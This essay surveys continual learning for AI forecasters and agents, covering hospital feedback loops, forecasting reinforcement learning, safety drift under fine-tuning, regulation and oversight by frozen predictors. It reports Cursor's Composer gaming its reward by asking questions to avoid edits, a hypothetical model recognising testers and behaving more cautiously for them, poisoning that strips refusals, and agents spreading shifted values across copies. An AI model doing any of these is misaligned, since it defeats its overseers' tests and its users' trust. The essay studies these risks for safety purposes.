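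This gave higher accuracy on new tasks and much less forgetting than ordinary training on worked examples, and a single model learned several skills in a row without getting worse at the earlier ones. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than with a standard reinforcement learning method. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) is more cautious and describes nearly seamless continual learning as a claimed benefit of these methods.

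Self-distillation can teach a model only what its teacher copy can work out from text in the context window. If Byrnes is right that a model with fixed weights cannot learn a deep new subject by reading textbooks, the teacher copy could not learn the subject either, and so could not pass it on.

All of these methods address whether a network can learn something new, and they work the same way whatever the source. An expert's example of good forecasting contains no outcome feedback, but a published forecast does if the operator chose it because it came true. Making updates easier would also tempt operators to make more of them, and each one needs the same check.

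### Hospital models and the deaths they prevent

A better learning algorithm won't help if the new data reflect the old model's effects. Vaid, Sawant and colleagues used simulations based on 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston to estimate how much harm this could do in hospitals (*Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, 2023).

Suppose a model predicts that a patient will probably die, the doctors act on the prediction, and the patient survives. The hospital's records now link a dangerous pattern of test results to survival. A new model trained on these records will learn that the pattern is less dangerous than it is.

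To simulate this, Vaid and colleagues divided the records into ten periods. They trained a model on one period, pretended to use it in the next by changing some of the deaths it correctly predicted into survivals, and then retrained it on the altered records. Each time, they set the alarm to catch 90 per cent of deaths and measured the model's specificity, the share of survivors for whom it correctly raised no alarm. A single retraining reduced a mortality model's specificity by 9 to 39 per cent.

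Their earlier preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), reports that specificity on the Boston data fell from 0.44 to 0.27 after one retraining, even though doctors had prevented only 5 per cent of the deaths that the model correctly predicted. For every 1,000 patients who survive, false alarms rose from 560 to 730.

Another assumption may explain part of this surprisingly large effect from so few prevented deaths. The simulation also assumed that doctors would neglect 1 per cent of the patients whom the model had correctly judged safe, and that these patients would die. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die. The model flags 90 of them, and doctors save four or five. Of the 900 who would survive, the model judges about 400 safe, and four of these die of neglect. Those four looked healthy, so to keep flagging 90 per cent of deaths, the next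 model may have to flag many more healthy-looking patients. This would also fit how little further specificity fell when doctors prevented many more deaths. Averaged over all the retrainings, it fell from 0.60 to 0.48 when they prevented 5 per cent of predicted deaths, and to 0.41 when they prevented half.

Using one model can also make another perform worse. After doctors used a model that predicted kidney injury, a later model for predicting deaths had 8 to 15 per cent lower specificity, because preventing kidney injuries had also prevented some deaths.

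Vaid and colleagues tried two remedies: leaving out patients whose predictions doctors had acted on, and marking those patients in the data. In the retraining simulation, these steps repaired most of the damage to one measure of accuracy but did not restore specificity. They conclude that no way of updating seems to work in every case, and that hospitals may have to record how they use each model. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine still has no systematic science of retraining.

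The University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* quotes a team member as saying that the findings apply to predictive models in general, and that a carelessly deployed model can eventually "render itself useless". The mechanism is probably general, but the simulation did not show a model becoming useless. Performance fell mostly in the first one or two retrainings and then roughly levelled off.

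These hospital forecasts tend to be self-defeating, while the bank's tend to be self-fulfilling. In both cases, retraining fits the model to outcomes that earlier forecasts altered, but it doesn't reward any model for altering them. The harm comes from treating the records as if the earlier model had not affected them.

### Practice on questions that have been settled

An operator can also train a forecaster on questions whose outcomes are already known. The operator gives it only information from before the outcome, asks for a probability, and rewards it according to what happened. This training mostly improves how the forecaster uses evidence, though it may also add some recent facts.

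Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, trained a model with 14 billion weights to forecast events. They took 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. A second set of experiments added about 100,000 questions written by software. The model saw each question only once, in order of date, because a model that sees a question again can memorize the answer instead of learning to forecast.

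On 1,265 later questions, a combination of seven forecasts from the best trained model had a squared error of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, which was probably at least ten times as large. Polymarket's prices were still much more accurate, at 0.151. In simulated betting, the trained model earned $52 on stakes of $433, compared with $39 for o1.

At first, the training often made the model wildly overconfident. Turtel and colleagues used a common method called GRPO, in which the model makes several forecasts for one question and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. The standard version also divides each difference by the spread of scores in the group. Suppose an event has a 10 per cent chance and the model tries forecasts of 0 and 0.1. If the event does not happen, the forecast of 0 wins by 0.01. If it does, the forecast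 of 0.1 wins by 0.19. On average the honest forecast comes out ahead, by

0.1 × 0.19 − 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.01.

But with only two forecasts, dividing by the spread gives every win the same weight, whatever the margin, and the forecast of 0 wins nine times out of ten. With the standard version, 39 per cent of the model's forecasts were below 10 per cent or above 90 per cent. When Turtel and colleagues removed the division, the share fell to 8 per cent.

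None of these forecasts could influence the events they were about, because those events were already over. An operator who sees live forecasts drift towards 0 or 1 therefore cannot conclude from this alone that the system has learned to exploit its influence.

Later projects mostly support the finding that such practice helps. In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion weights on 5,120 questions made from news. Its squared error on 293 separate Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179, compared with 0.211 for a related model seven times its size. Mantic's training, described by Thinking Machines, raised gpt-oss-120b from 38.6 to 45.8 on a scale where always answering 50 per cent scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. That put it slightly ahead of the best general models. However, Mantic's training questions ran until December 2025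 and its test questions came from the second quarter of that year, so some of the gain could come from the model having learned what happened in 2025.

Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained their model to search, using over 2,100 settled questions and filters that blocked later information. On a test of 265 questions, its squared error was 0.254, compared with 0.256 for Claude Opus 4.5, and it cost about 5 per cent as much. The saving is impressive, but the difference in accuracy is tiny for a test of that size, and always answering 50 per cent would have scored 0.25, slightly better than either model.

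### When a settled outcome is not independent

*Future-as-Label* describes its outcomes as "independent of the model", which is why this kind of training does not reward influence. For example, answering 0 to a question about an election that is already over does not make the result more predictable.

Developers work hard to stop models from finding the answers, so that the practice is realistic. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) used fixed monthly copies of the news instead of online search, because websites update old articles. They gave the model only articles from at least a month before each answer. They kept 52,183 of roughly 745,000 candidate questions. When they skipped the step that removed hints from the questions, training made the model worse at forecasting. *Curating the Future*, a later version of the paper, also reports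 that training on uncurated questions lowered performance.

These cut-off dates stop a model from looking up an outcome, but an earlier model's forecasts could still have changed that outcome. Suppose the bank service's first model has training data up to January, and the service starts publishing forecasts in June. Questions settled between February and May are new to the model, and the service cannot have affected them. But the model that replaces it a year later has data up to the following January, so every bank question that is new to this model was settled while the service was publishing.

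Training on those questions still wouldn't reward the new model for influence, because it cannot change the past. But if the old service published a forecast of 0.2 and 32 per cent of the banks had runs, the new model would learn to predict 0.32, much as the hospital models learned from altered records. The operator could exclude every question that the old service's forecasts might have affected and train on foreign elections or the weather instead. This may still improve the model's general forecasting, but the model wouldn't learn how bank runs have changed, which was the reason for updating it.

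The choice of reward matters too. The LessWrong post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* describes first training models to predict Polymarket prices and then switching to real outcomes. Prices gave a steadier signal but introduced biases. They are also much easier to influence than most events. If traders follow a forecaster, the price may move towards its forecast long before anyone knows the outcome. A forecaster rewarded for matching later prices would then be rewarded for persuading traders.

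### Updates from what users do

Training on users' behaviour makes a model's effect on people part of the reward by design. Cursor's Tab, which suggests a programmer's next edit, uses a method called policy gradient. If *s* is the state of the programmer's code, *a* the suggestion, *R* the reward and π(*a* | *s*) the chance that the model makes the suggestion, training follows the slope

∇J = E[R × ∇ log π(a | s)].

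Training makes a suggestion more likely if it received a positive reward and less likely if the reward was negative. As Jain explains, this works only if the suggestions come from the model being trained, so Cursor has to release each new version to users to collect data for the next. Releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours in September 2025.

The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so if programmers otherwise worked as before, they accepted about the same number of suggestions in total. Tab improved mainly by interrupting them less often with suggestions they didn't want.

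Composer, Cursor's coding agent, gets new weights as often as every five hours. Users kept slightly more of its edits and complained slightly less, and their waiting time fell by 10.3 per cent. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training gives a model more ways to cheat, but that real users make cheating harder to get away with. They add that each attempt reveals a flaw that can be fixed.

Cursor's own example partly contradicts this. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it learned to avoid risky edits by asking the user questions, since it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. Left alone, it would have edited less and less. Cursor noticed this through its own monitoring and changed the reward. Users would be even less help in detecting a misleading forecast. A programmer can see that code doesn't run, but a depositor who reads that the risk is 5 per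 cent can't tell whether it is really 20 per cent.

A model that forecasts bank runs and is trained on customers' ratings might learn to give reassuring figures because people like them, and its reward would not include accuracy. Withholding its answers would not prevent this, since customers have to see the answers to rate them. If Cursor carries out its plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations, the feedback will come from a much smaller group, which the model could influence more strongly.

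### Daily rewards for live forecasts

FutureWorld, a training system from researchers in China, updates a forecaster's weights every day based on how its own recent forecasts turned out (Han, Zhang and colleagues, *FutureWorld*, 2026). At 20:00 the system gives the model 500 questions that should be settled the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84 to 85 degrees Fahrenheit. The model searches the web and makes four separate forecasts for each question. At 20:30 the next day, the system collects the answers, calculates the squared errors and adjusts the weights with GRPO. On average about 36 per cent of questions had no available answer by then, and the system discarded them.

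Han and colleagues trained three small models on live questions for eight days. Accuracy, squared error and calibration (how well the probabilities matched actual frequencies) generally improved, and in some cases a trained model beat GPT-5.4 with web search on a separate daily test. But they did not compare this with the same amount of training on settled questions, so it isn't clear that using live questions helped. Live questions guarantee that the answer isn't online yet, but they are no longer necessary for teaching a model to search, since Afifi and colleagues did that with old questions. Eight days is also too short to show that a model can keep up with a changing world, and training on questions that are settled overnight teaches a model little about slower events.

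These experiments probably did not reward the predictor for influencing outcomes, because no forecast can change the temperature in Dallas, and Han and colleagues do not describe anyone acting on the forecasts. They discuss late answers and access to market prices as limitations, but not forecasts that change outcomes. A commercial service that trained this way while publishing its forecasts would have to address that problem.

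A technical detail determines how much the training would reward influence. In the bank example, publishing a forecast *p* makes the chance of a run 0.2 + 0.6*p*. Suppose the service produces two forecasts for each bank, 0.1 and 0.2.

| How the training compares the forecasts | Expected error of 0.1 | Expected error of 0.2 | Forecasts move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each forecast goes to different banks and is scored on their outcomes | 0.218 | 0.232 | Down, towards 0 |
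| Both are for the same bank, one is published at random, and both are scored on its outcome | 0.242 | 0.214 | Up, towards 0.5 |

When two forecasts share an outcome, any gain from making it more predictable goes to both and cancels out when their scores are compared. Hudson's zero-sum scores work for a similar reason. GRPO compares forecasts this way, so in this simple case it would behave like ordinary refitting and would not push the forecasts towards an extreme. The version of ReMax that Turtel and colleagues found most accurate instead compares each reward with a learned estimate of the usual reward. If an operator used it on published forecasts, it could reward a forecast for making its own outcome more predictable.

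This gives only partial protection. With GRPO, the forecasts would still climb towards 0.5 and cause more bank runs. The calculation also leaves out any effect of today's forecast on next week's questions. Training on live outcomes would still break Bengio and colleagues' rule against feedback from deployment.

An operator who wants live practice has two safer choices. One is to train only on forecasts that nobody sees, as a counterfactual oracle does. FutureWorld's experiments came close to this, but a public service could not use the forecasts it trained on. The other is to leave outcomes out of the reward. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on 680 questions that were all settled after training ended, so no outcome could have affected it. The reward comes from a rubric, a set of criteria for judging the model's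 work. Han and colleagues object that rewards of this kind do not fully match accurate prediction, much as Silver and Sutton object to experts judging advice before anyone has tried it.

It is probably best to retrain the bank-run forecaster occasionally on records that link each forecast to its outcome, with extra training on questions whose outcomes it could not have affected. It would adapt more slowly than with daily rewards, but nobody has yet shown that daily rewards make a better forecaster. The next table compares the four ways of updating.

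| Form of update | Main benefit | How the predictor's effects can return | Safeguard | Cost of the safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled retraining on newer text or records | New facts and new relations between them | The new data include events that old forecasts changed | Record each forecast with its outcome, or exclude affected cases | Detailed record-keeping, or the loss of informative cases, and accuracy may still not recover |
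| Practice on settled questions | Better use of evidence | Earlier published forecasts may have changed the answers | Use a cut-off date before the first published forecast, or exclude affected questions | Suitable questions run out, and the model learns little about recent changes in the affected subject |
| Frequent updates from user behaviour | Quick adjustment to what users accept | Users' reactions to the output are the reward | Keep those reactions out of the predictor's training | The operator gives up this form of learning |
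| Daily rewards from live outcomes | A constant supply of new questions whose answers are not yet online | People may act on a forecast before the outcome that determines its reward | Train only on withheld forecasts | Nobody can use those forecasts, and training is slower if only a few are withheld |

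## Testing and regulating a model that keeps changing

A second advantage of freezing a model is that people use the same model that testers examined. This advantage does not depend on what the model's training rewards. Even a rainfall forecaster, which cannot influence the weather, loses it if its weights change after the tests.

If a model learns from its users after a government institute has tested it, the institute's report gradually stops describing the model people are using, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) explains.

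### How a test result expires

The essay's example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant whose weights change whenever users accept, reject or correct its suggestions. Before release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and gives only limited help with exploiting known software flaws. Six months later it may be much better at exploiting flaws, because security researchers have discussed them with it for good reasons. It may also refuse less often, because users who objected to a refusal usually had legitimate purposes and were happier when it complied. It may also have learned to recognise testers' formal, systematic questions and to answer them more cautiously than other requests. Repeating the tests could reveal the first two changes but not the third.

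A change in memory can also make a test result out of date, although the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats memory as a separate and easier problem because an operator can delete a harmful document. If testers examine the bank-run forecaster with an empty notes file, their results may not hold once the file contains the advice "go lower". Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore want testers to consider all three levels of continual learning. They point out that even within one long conversation, current models can lose some accuracy and become easier to talk out of a refusal.

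Concept drift can make an accuracy test out of date even when the forecaster is frozen.

The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* warns that current testing methods cost too much to repeat after every update. In one of its hypothetical futures, every Fortune 500 company uses its own model, updated every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Even Cursor's Composer can get almost five new versions a day, or one about every five hours, which is hardly enough time for experts to test whether a model will help with biological weapons.

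Checks that take less work may help, and the talk suggests metamorphic testing, which checks relations that should hold whatever the right answers are. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way by day and by night, even after the laws change. For the bank-run forecaster, a program could check that changing a bank's name leaves the forecast the same, and that a run by this Friday never gets a higher probability than a run by next Friday. The program could repeat these checks thousands of times after every update without waiting for any outcomes. However, a forecaster that halved every probability would still pass them.

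Researchers could also look inside the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests that if they knew which 50 internal features produced the model's refusals, they could check those features after every batch of updates and might notice damage before the model's behaviour changed. Current methods for finding such features assume that the model stays the same, so this is still a research proposal.

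### Harmless data can weaken refusals

CodeBot is imaginary, but experiments on fine-tuning show that ordinary training can undo safety training. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) took open models that had been trained to refuse harmful requests and trained each one further on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded. The table gives the percentage that succeeded for two of the models, averaged over the stages of further training.

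| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Ordinary further training | 36.7 | 44.2 |
| With a penalty for departing from the original model's outputs | 33.5 | 43.6 |
| With protection for weights that matter to earlier tasks | 17.4 | 40.2 |
| On a random sample of the data | 31.1 | 31.9 |
| On selected examples | 10.2 | 18.3 |

The last row shows their remedy. They measure the size of each example's gradient, which indicates how training on that example would change the weights. They leave out examples with unusually high or low errors, then train on the 20 per cent of each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. In a third model, Qwen3-4B, this reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 16.6 to 6.0 per cent.

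The examples with the largest gradients do the most damage, although nothing in their text is harmful. Many have a very short answer to a question the model would have answered at length, so learning them requires a large change. Bach and colleagues think such changes pull the model back towards its state before safety training. Their measurements fit this explanation, but the correlations inside the network are modest. The remedy adds 51 per cent to the computation, and even with it, both models in the table are still about five or six times as easy to attack as they were originally.

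These results are a reason for caution about "drift bounds", a suggestion from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that would require retesting whenever a model had changed too much from the version tested. In the experiment, penalising changes in the model's outputs did little to preserve its refusals. A penalty is weaker than a fixed limit, so this doesn't show that limits would fail, but a regulator would have to choose carefully what to measure. Earlier research that Bach and colleagues cite also found that refusals tend to collapse suddenly once the weights have moved far enough, so a model could seem fine until shortly before it failed.

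In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models via Coupled Weight and Activation Constraints*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report similar problems in four other open models, which they trained to judge the sentiment of short texts, sort news by topic and solve mathematics problems. After ordinary training, the models gave unsafe answers to between 42 and 66 per cent of malicious prompts, depending on the model. Their remedy restricts weight changes to directions that barely affect how the model responds to harmful prompts, and penalises changes in internal features linked to refusal. This lowered the range to between 10 and 24 per cent. But when they made each training step much larger, the share of unsafe answers rose from 35 to 68 per cent even with the remedy.

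People may also deliberately feed harmful data to a model that learns from the public. In *Learning to Stay Safe*, Goel, Maji and Mazumder (2026) trained five small models on 300 harmful examples, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from below 9 per cent to above 96 per cent. Their remedy, which holds the model closer to its original behaviour whenever a batch of training data looks risky, kept the share below 10 per cent. Without such protection, a few hundred harmful examples among millions of user sessions might be enough to make a model unsafe, though the models in the experiment were trained only on the harmful examples and went through them 20 times.

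All these models have 9 billion weights or fewer, and larger models may be more robust. The tests also mostly measure refusals of openly harmful requests, whereas a forecaster's most important safety behaviour is its guardrail's ability to detect that an answer would cause harm. Training on ordinary banking records might weaken that ability in a similar way, but these experiments did not test any guardrails.

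### When safety training no longer comes last

Developers now freeze a model after its safety training, so nothing it learns later can override that training in the weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that continual learning would end this advantage. The model's work after release would become another stage of training, with success at the job as its objective, and developers could no longer choose all the data. The post compares this with how jobs can change people, such as by making someone paid by the hour less honest about how long things take, or a salesperson more manipulative.

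An agent might also change its values by thinking about them. If its developer wants it to be helpful, harmless and honest, it might find that these aims conflict and decide to always put one of them first. It might also come to see all its values as cases of a single, simpler one, much as someone with ordinary moral views may become a utilitarian. The post calls this "value systematization", a term from the researcher Richard Ngo. Unlike a chatbot without memory, an agent that keeps learning could save such a conclusion.

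If thousands of copies share a memory or the same weight updates, a conclusion that one copy saves can affect the rest. Some chatbot personas have already spread indirectly, by persuading users to post prompts that recreate them. The post adds Alex Mallen's argument that values involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread this way, because an agent that holds them has a reason to shape what later copies learn.

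The first of these routes has the best evidence, because the fine-tuning experiments show that even harmless data can weaken safety training. The second is much more speculative, and the post acknowledges that other researchers doubt whether agents would question their highest goals. The third doesn't require an agent with goals. If every copy of the bank-run forecaster reads the same notes file, one bad note could affect the forecasts for every bank.

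If a model keeps learning after release, its developers no longer have the final say over what it learns. This would also weaken two precautions they take before release, testing the model and filtering its training data. Testers can fill an agent's memory with invented notes, but they would find it hard to invent months of events that plausibly led to one another. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, but an agent could still learn it after release, and a malicious user could supply it in pieces too small to attract attention.

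The post also lists benefits, including the automation of safety research. If an agent writes its memories in ordinary language, monitors can read them along with its reasoning and actions. A developer who finds a new kind of bad behaviour could quickly train the agent out of it. An honest agent that remembers what it did could give a better account of it. The post cautions that a method that teaches new skills well might not teach alignment equally well.

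Developers could keep safety training as the last stage of training by repeating a little of it before releasing each new version. The post describes a hypothetical in which this happens every day. The talk *What happens after we solve continual learning?* describes the full process as too expensive to repeat, and nobody yet knows whether a short version would be enough. The risks would also be much smaller if developers limited how far an agent could change and kept its updates readable. According to the post, companies are somewhat unlikely to offer the public agents without such limits. They might instead keep the learning agent inside the company and release a tested snapshot fairly often, much as they release frozen models now.

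### Testing where a model could go

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing the whole course of a system's learning as well as the version at release. Evaluators would put many copies in a sandbox, an artificial environment where simulated users interact with them over many sessions. The evaluators would periodically pause the learning and measure each copy's abilities and tendencies. The records would show what the system could turn into, and evaluators could also use them to train a monitor. The monitor would use a released system's current state and upcoming experiences to predict how its behaviour would change, and would warn the operator in time to intervene.

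For the bank-run forecaster, the sandbox could contain simulated depositors who follow the formula 0.2 + 0.6*p. Suppose the operator refits each copy of the forecaster to the latest frequency of runs. If two copies start with forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9, the gap between them shrinks by 40 per cent each round, from 0.8 to about 0.06 after five rounds. Updates that bring different starting points together are called contractive, and Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend them because they make a system's future easier to predict. But here every copy approaches 0.5, and half the banks have runs. Even if a monitor predicted this perfectly, the runs would still be a disaster unless someone acted on the prediction.

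If the copies instead learn from their scores, those that start below 0.5 end at 0 and those that start above it end at 1. These end points are called attractors. If the evaluators start every copy at 0.2, they will see only copies that become too reassuring. A panic after release could push the real forecaster above 0.5, and it would then become alarmist, which no sandbox run had shown. Pacchiardi and colleagues concede that one run can reveal a new attractor but no number of runs can prove that there are no others.

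They also concede that tiny differences may grow until prediction becomes impossible, as they do in weather forecasting. For example, if each update increases the same learner's distance from 0.5 by 20 per cent, copies that start at 0.499 and 0.501 will reach about 0.39 and 0.61 after 26 updates. Measuring the starting point ten times more precisely would let a monitor predict only about 13 updates further ahead.

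Whether language models behave like this is an open question. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to test it on current systems that have memory. They also suggest stopping a system from learning beyond the point where predictions are reliable, and pausing or reversing its learning when a monitor can no longer track it. Reversing an update restores the forecaster, but it can't undo consequences such as a bank failure.

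The proposal's hardest requirement may be simulating the users. The example works because the depositors follow a known formula, but the operator of a real service would be testing the forecaster partly because nobody knew how depositors would react.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act allows "high-risk" systems to keep learning after release but makes their developers responsible for feedback loops. High-risk is a legal category that includes software for judging whether people are creditworthy. Under Article 15(4), the developer must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations", and must take suitable measures against any such loops.

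These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review (2026) reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws.

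The wording fits the bank example imperfectly. Refitting produces a forecast of 0.5, which is accurate and so not obviously biased, regardless of how much harm it has done. A forecaster with fixed weights also has a feedback loop if it finds news about its own forecasts, but it may not count as a system that continues to learn. Forecasting bank runs is also not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15(4) probably wouldn't apply to the service.

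The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that current rules, including the AI Act, assume a clear line between developing a system and using it. This is largely true, though Article 43(4) of the Act makes an exception for continual learning. A high-risk system normally needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial if the developer determined them in advance and documented them for the first assessment.

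### The FDA's plans for future changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has developed the same idea in more detail. Its 2019 discussion paper, *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software as a Medical Device*, distinguishes locked algorithms from adaptive ones. A locked algorithm gives the same result whenever it receives the same input, and does not change with use. An adaptive algorithm changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. This definition of "locked" requires more than fixed weights. A language model with fixed weights can still answer the same question differently if it chooses its words partly at random, and its behaviour can change with use if it has a notes file.

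Manufacturers usually need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, a manufacturer that follows it can make the changes it describes without another submission. The FDA's final guidance from December 2024, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, divides a plan into three parts. The FDA has no authority over bank forecasts, but a financial regulator could ask for something similar.

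| Part of the plan | What the FDA expects | What the bank-run service might write |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Specific changes that keep the device within its intended use | Every three months, retrain the forecaster on newer records that pair each forecast with its outcome. Add no new kinds of event and no reward for the results of published forecasts |
| Modification protocol | Methods for managing data, retraining, testing and releasing the update | Test accuracy on banks for which the service published no forecast, test the guardrail on a fixed set of harmful cases, and keep the previous version ready |
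| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks | Weigh better accuracy against the risk that earlier forecasts have distorted the records or that retraining has weakened the guardrail |

If a new version fails its tests, the service keeps the old one. The operator has to go back to the regulator before doing anything the plan doesn't cover, such as training on customers' ratings.

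The plan should limit how much worse a new version can be than the version the regulator examined, as well as how much worse it can be than its predecessor. Suppose a new version passes if its squared error is at most 0.01 higher than its predecessor's. Over three years, 12 versions could pass in turn, and the last could have a squared error 0.12 higher than the version the regulator examined.

The choice of test cases matters even more, because choosing between versions by their live records can bring back the incentive that freezing was meant to remove. The operator could instead run a new version silently beside the old one, but the old version's forecasts would still affect the outcomes, as they do in hospital records. If the old version's forecast of 0.2 has raised the frequency of runs to 0.32, a silent version that predicts 0.32 scores better, but publishing its forecast would raise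 the frequency above 0.32.

This is why the table limits the accuracy test to banks for which the service published no forecast, ideally chosen at random. Even this test would break Bengio and colleagues' stricter rule against choosing versions by their errors after release. The operator could still use live results as an alarm, but should watch the number of bank runs as well as forecast accuracy.

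### No change, bounded change and continuous testing

A rule against any change after approval would let the service replace its forecaster only after a full new round of tests. If the rule used the FDA's definition of a locked algorithm, it would also forbid a notes file that changes the forecasts. The rule would suit the guardrail better than the forecaster. The guardrail's mistakes could be very harmful, and what counts as serious harm to a bank changes slowly, though the ways of causing it may change faster.

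Bounded change would allow the quarterly retraining in the plan, and could allow automatic updates if the plan described them and their tests precisely. It is harder to see how a plan could cover an agent that learns whatever its job requires, because nobody could list the changes in advance. A developer could specify at most the learning method and some limits on the results, and the fine-tuning experiments show how hard it is to choose limits that protect safety behaviour.

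Continuous testing would permit any change as long as the system kept passing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes one version, continuous certification, in which regulators would monitor a model's behaviour in real time. It also suggests logging what a model learns, so that investigators can trace a failure, and keeping the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn. The logs would be useful under any of the three approaches. Separation is difficult within a single network because skills and refusals depend on the same weights, but an operator could keep the guardrail in a separate frozen network. Continuous testing would still need tests that are practical to run after every update and that the model does not learn to recognise. The Initiative acknowledges that none of its suggestions is fully developed.

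## Whether learning agents would displace frozen predictors

A developer can avoid most of these testing problems by keeping its model fixed, but it may then lose customers to rivals whose models learn. The displacement argument against frozen predictors has three premises:

- Systems that keep learning from their work will be more useful than systems that don't.
- Users and firms will choose the more useful system.
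- A safe design that nobody uses protects nobody.

If all three are true, it hardly matters whether a frozen predictor is safe, because learning agents will be doing the work.

### Gwern's case for agents

The writer Gwern made an earlier form of the argument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which he began before GPT-3 existed. He was answering Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, who had proposed "tool AI" as a safer design. A tool works out the best action and displays it, while an agent also carries it out. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores the possible routes and has no reason to trick the driver into taking one.

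Gwern replies that people who have to approve every step become the bottleneck. If human oversight takes up half the time a trading system spends on each decision, better software can never make the system more than twice as fast as it is now. In chess played by teams of people and programs, the people at first added a lot, but from around 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. Customers also want results more than advice, as when a driver wants to reach a destination rather than learn the route.

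He also thinks agents will be more intelligent. An agent can do whatever a tool can, since it can choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. Choosing what to do also helps a system learn. For example, an experiment that can stop as soon as the answer is clear often needs only a fraction of the data that a fixed-size experiment needs.

The economic half of this argument has held up well. AI companies are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense, as *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also points out. But most of the agents that customers now pay for have fixed weights, so their success doesn't show that an agent that keeps learning after release would beat one that doesn't.

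Gwern's argument about intelligence supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because a predictor can use many of the things he counts as actions and still be consequence-invariant. A network can choose which parts of its input to concentrate on, as today's language models already do. A training program can choose which examples to study, and software can search for a better network design. None of these choices has to depend on what the system's published answers do to the world. Only interaction with the outside world, such as choosing the next experiment, brings the system's own effects back as data, and Bengio and colleagues would leave that to the code around their predictor.

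The meaning of "at least as good" also depends on the measure. In the bank example, a forecaster that has learned to use its influence misleads depositors and so gets a better score than an honest one. Gwern's proof assumes that an agent with enough data will learn not to act where acting is unhelpful, but here the score rewards acting.

Gwern concedes that laws and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents. But he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them, and he expects people to systematically prefer agents to tools unless the agents are considerably worse.

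### Work that a predictor can do for agents

A predictor can be useful without doing an agent's job. In forecasting tournaments, systems with fixed weights and good search have come close to the best human forecasters, and nobody has shown that daily rewards from live outcomes would make them better. The premise that learning systems are more useful is therefore unproven for forecasting, the one job predictors are built to do.

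Predictors could also be used in science. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, a talk on his Scientist AI design, Bengio (2025) compares the predictor to a theoretical scientist who tries to understand the data but plans no experiments. Gwern would object that whoever chooses the experiments learns faster. That is probably true, but an agent that runs a laboratory could still consult a separate predictor about what its results mean, just as experimenters use other people's theories.

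The most important use of frozen predictors may be oversight. In *The Case for Scientist AI*, LawZero (the non-profit that Bengio founded to build the design) describes a predictor that checks whether releasing an answer would cause harm. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, extend this check to agents' actions. If an agent proposes to install a software patch, the predictor estimates the chances that the patch will fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or open a new security hole. The surrounding software then compares these estimates with limits that people have set.

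More learning agents could then mean more work for predictors. Gwern's point about bottlenecks is also much weaker here, because the overseer is software. Removing a person who accounts for half the time of each decision doubles the speed, but a guardrail might account for only 5 per cent, and removing it would increase the speed by about 5 per cent.

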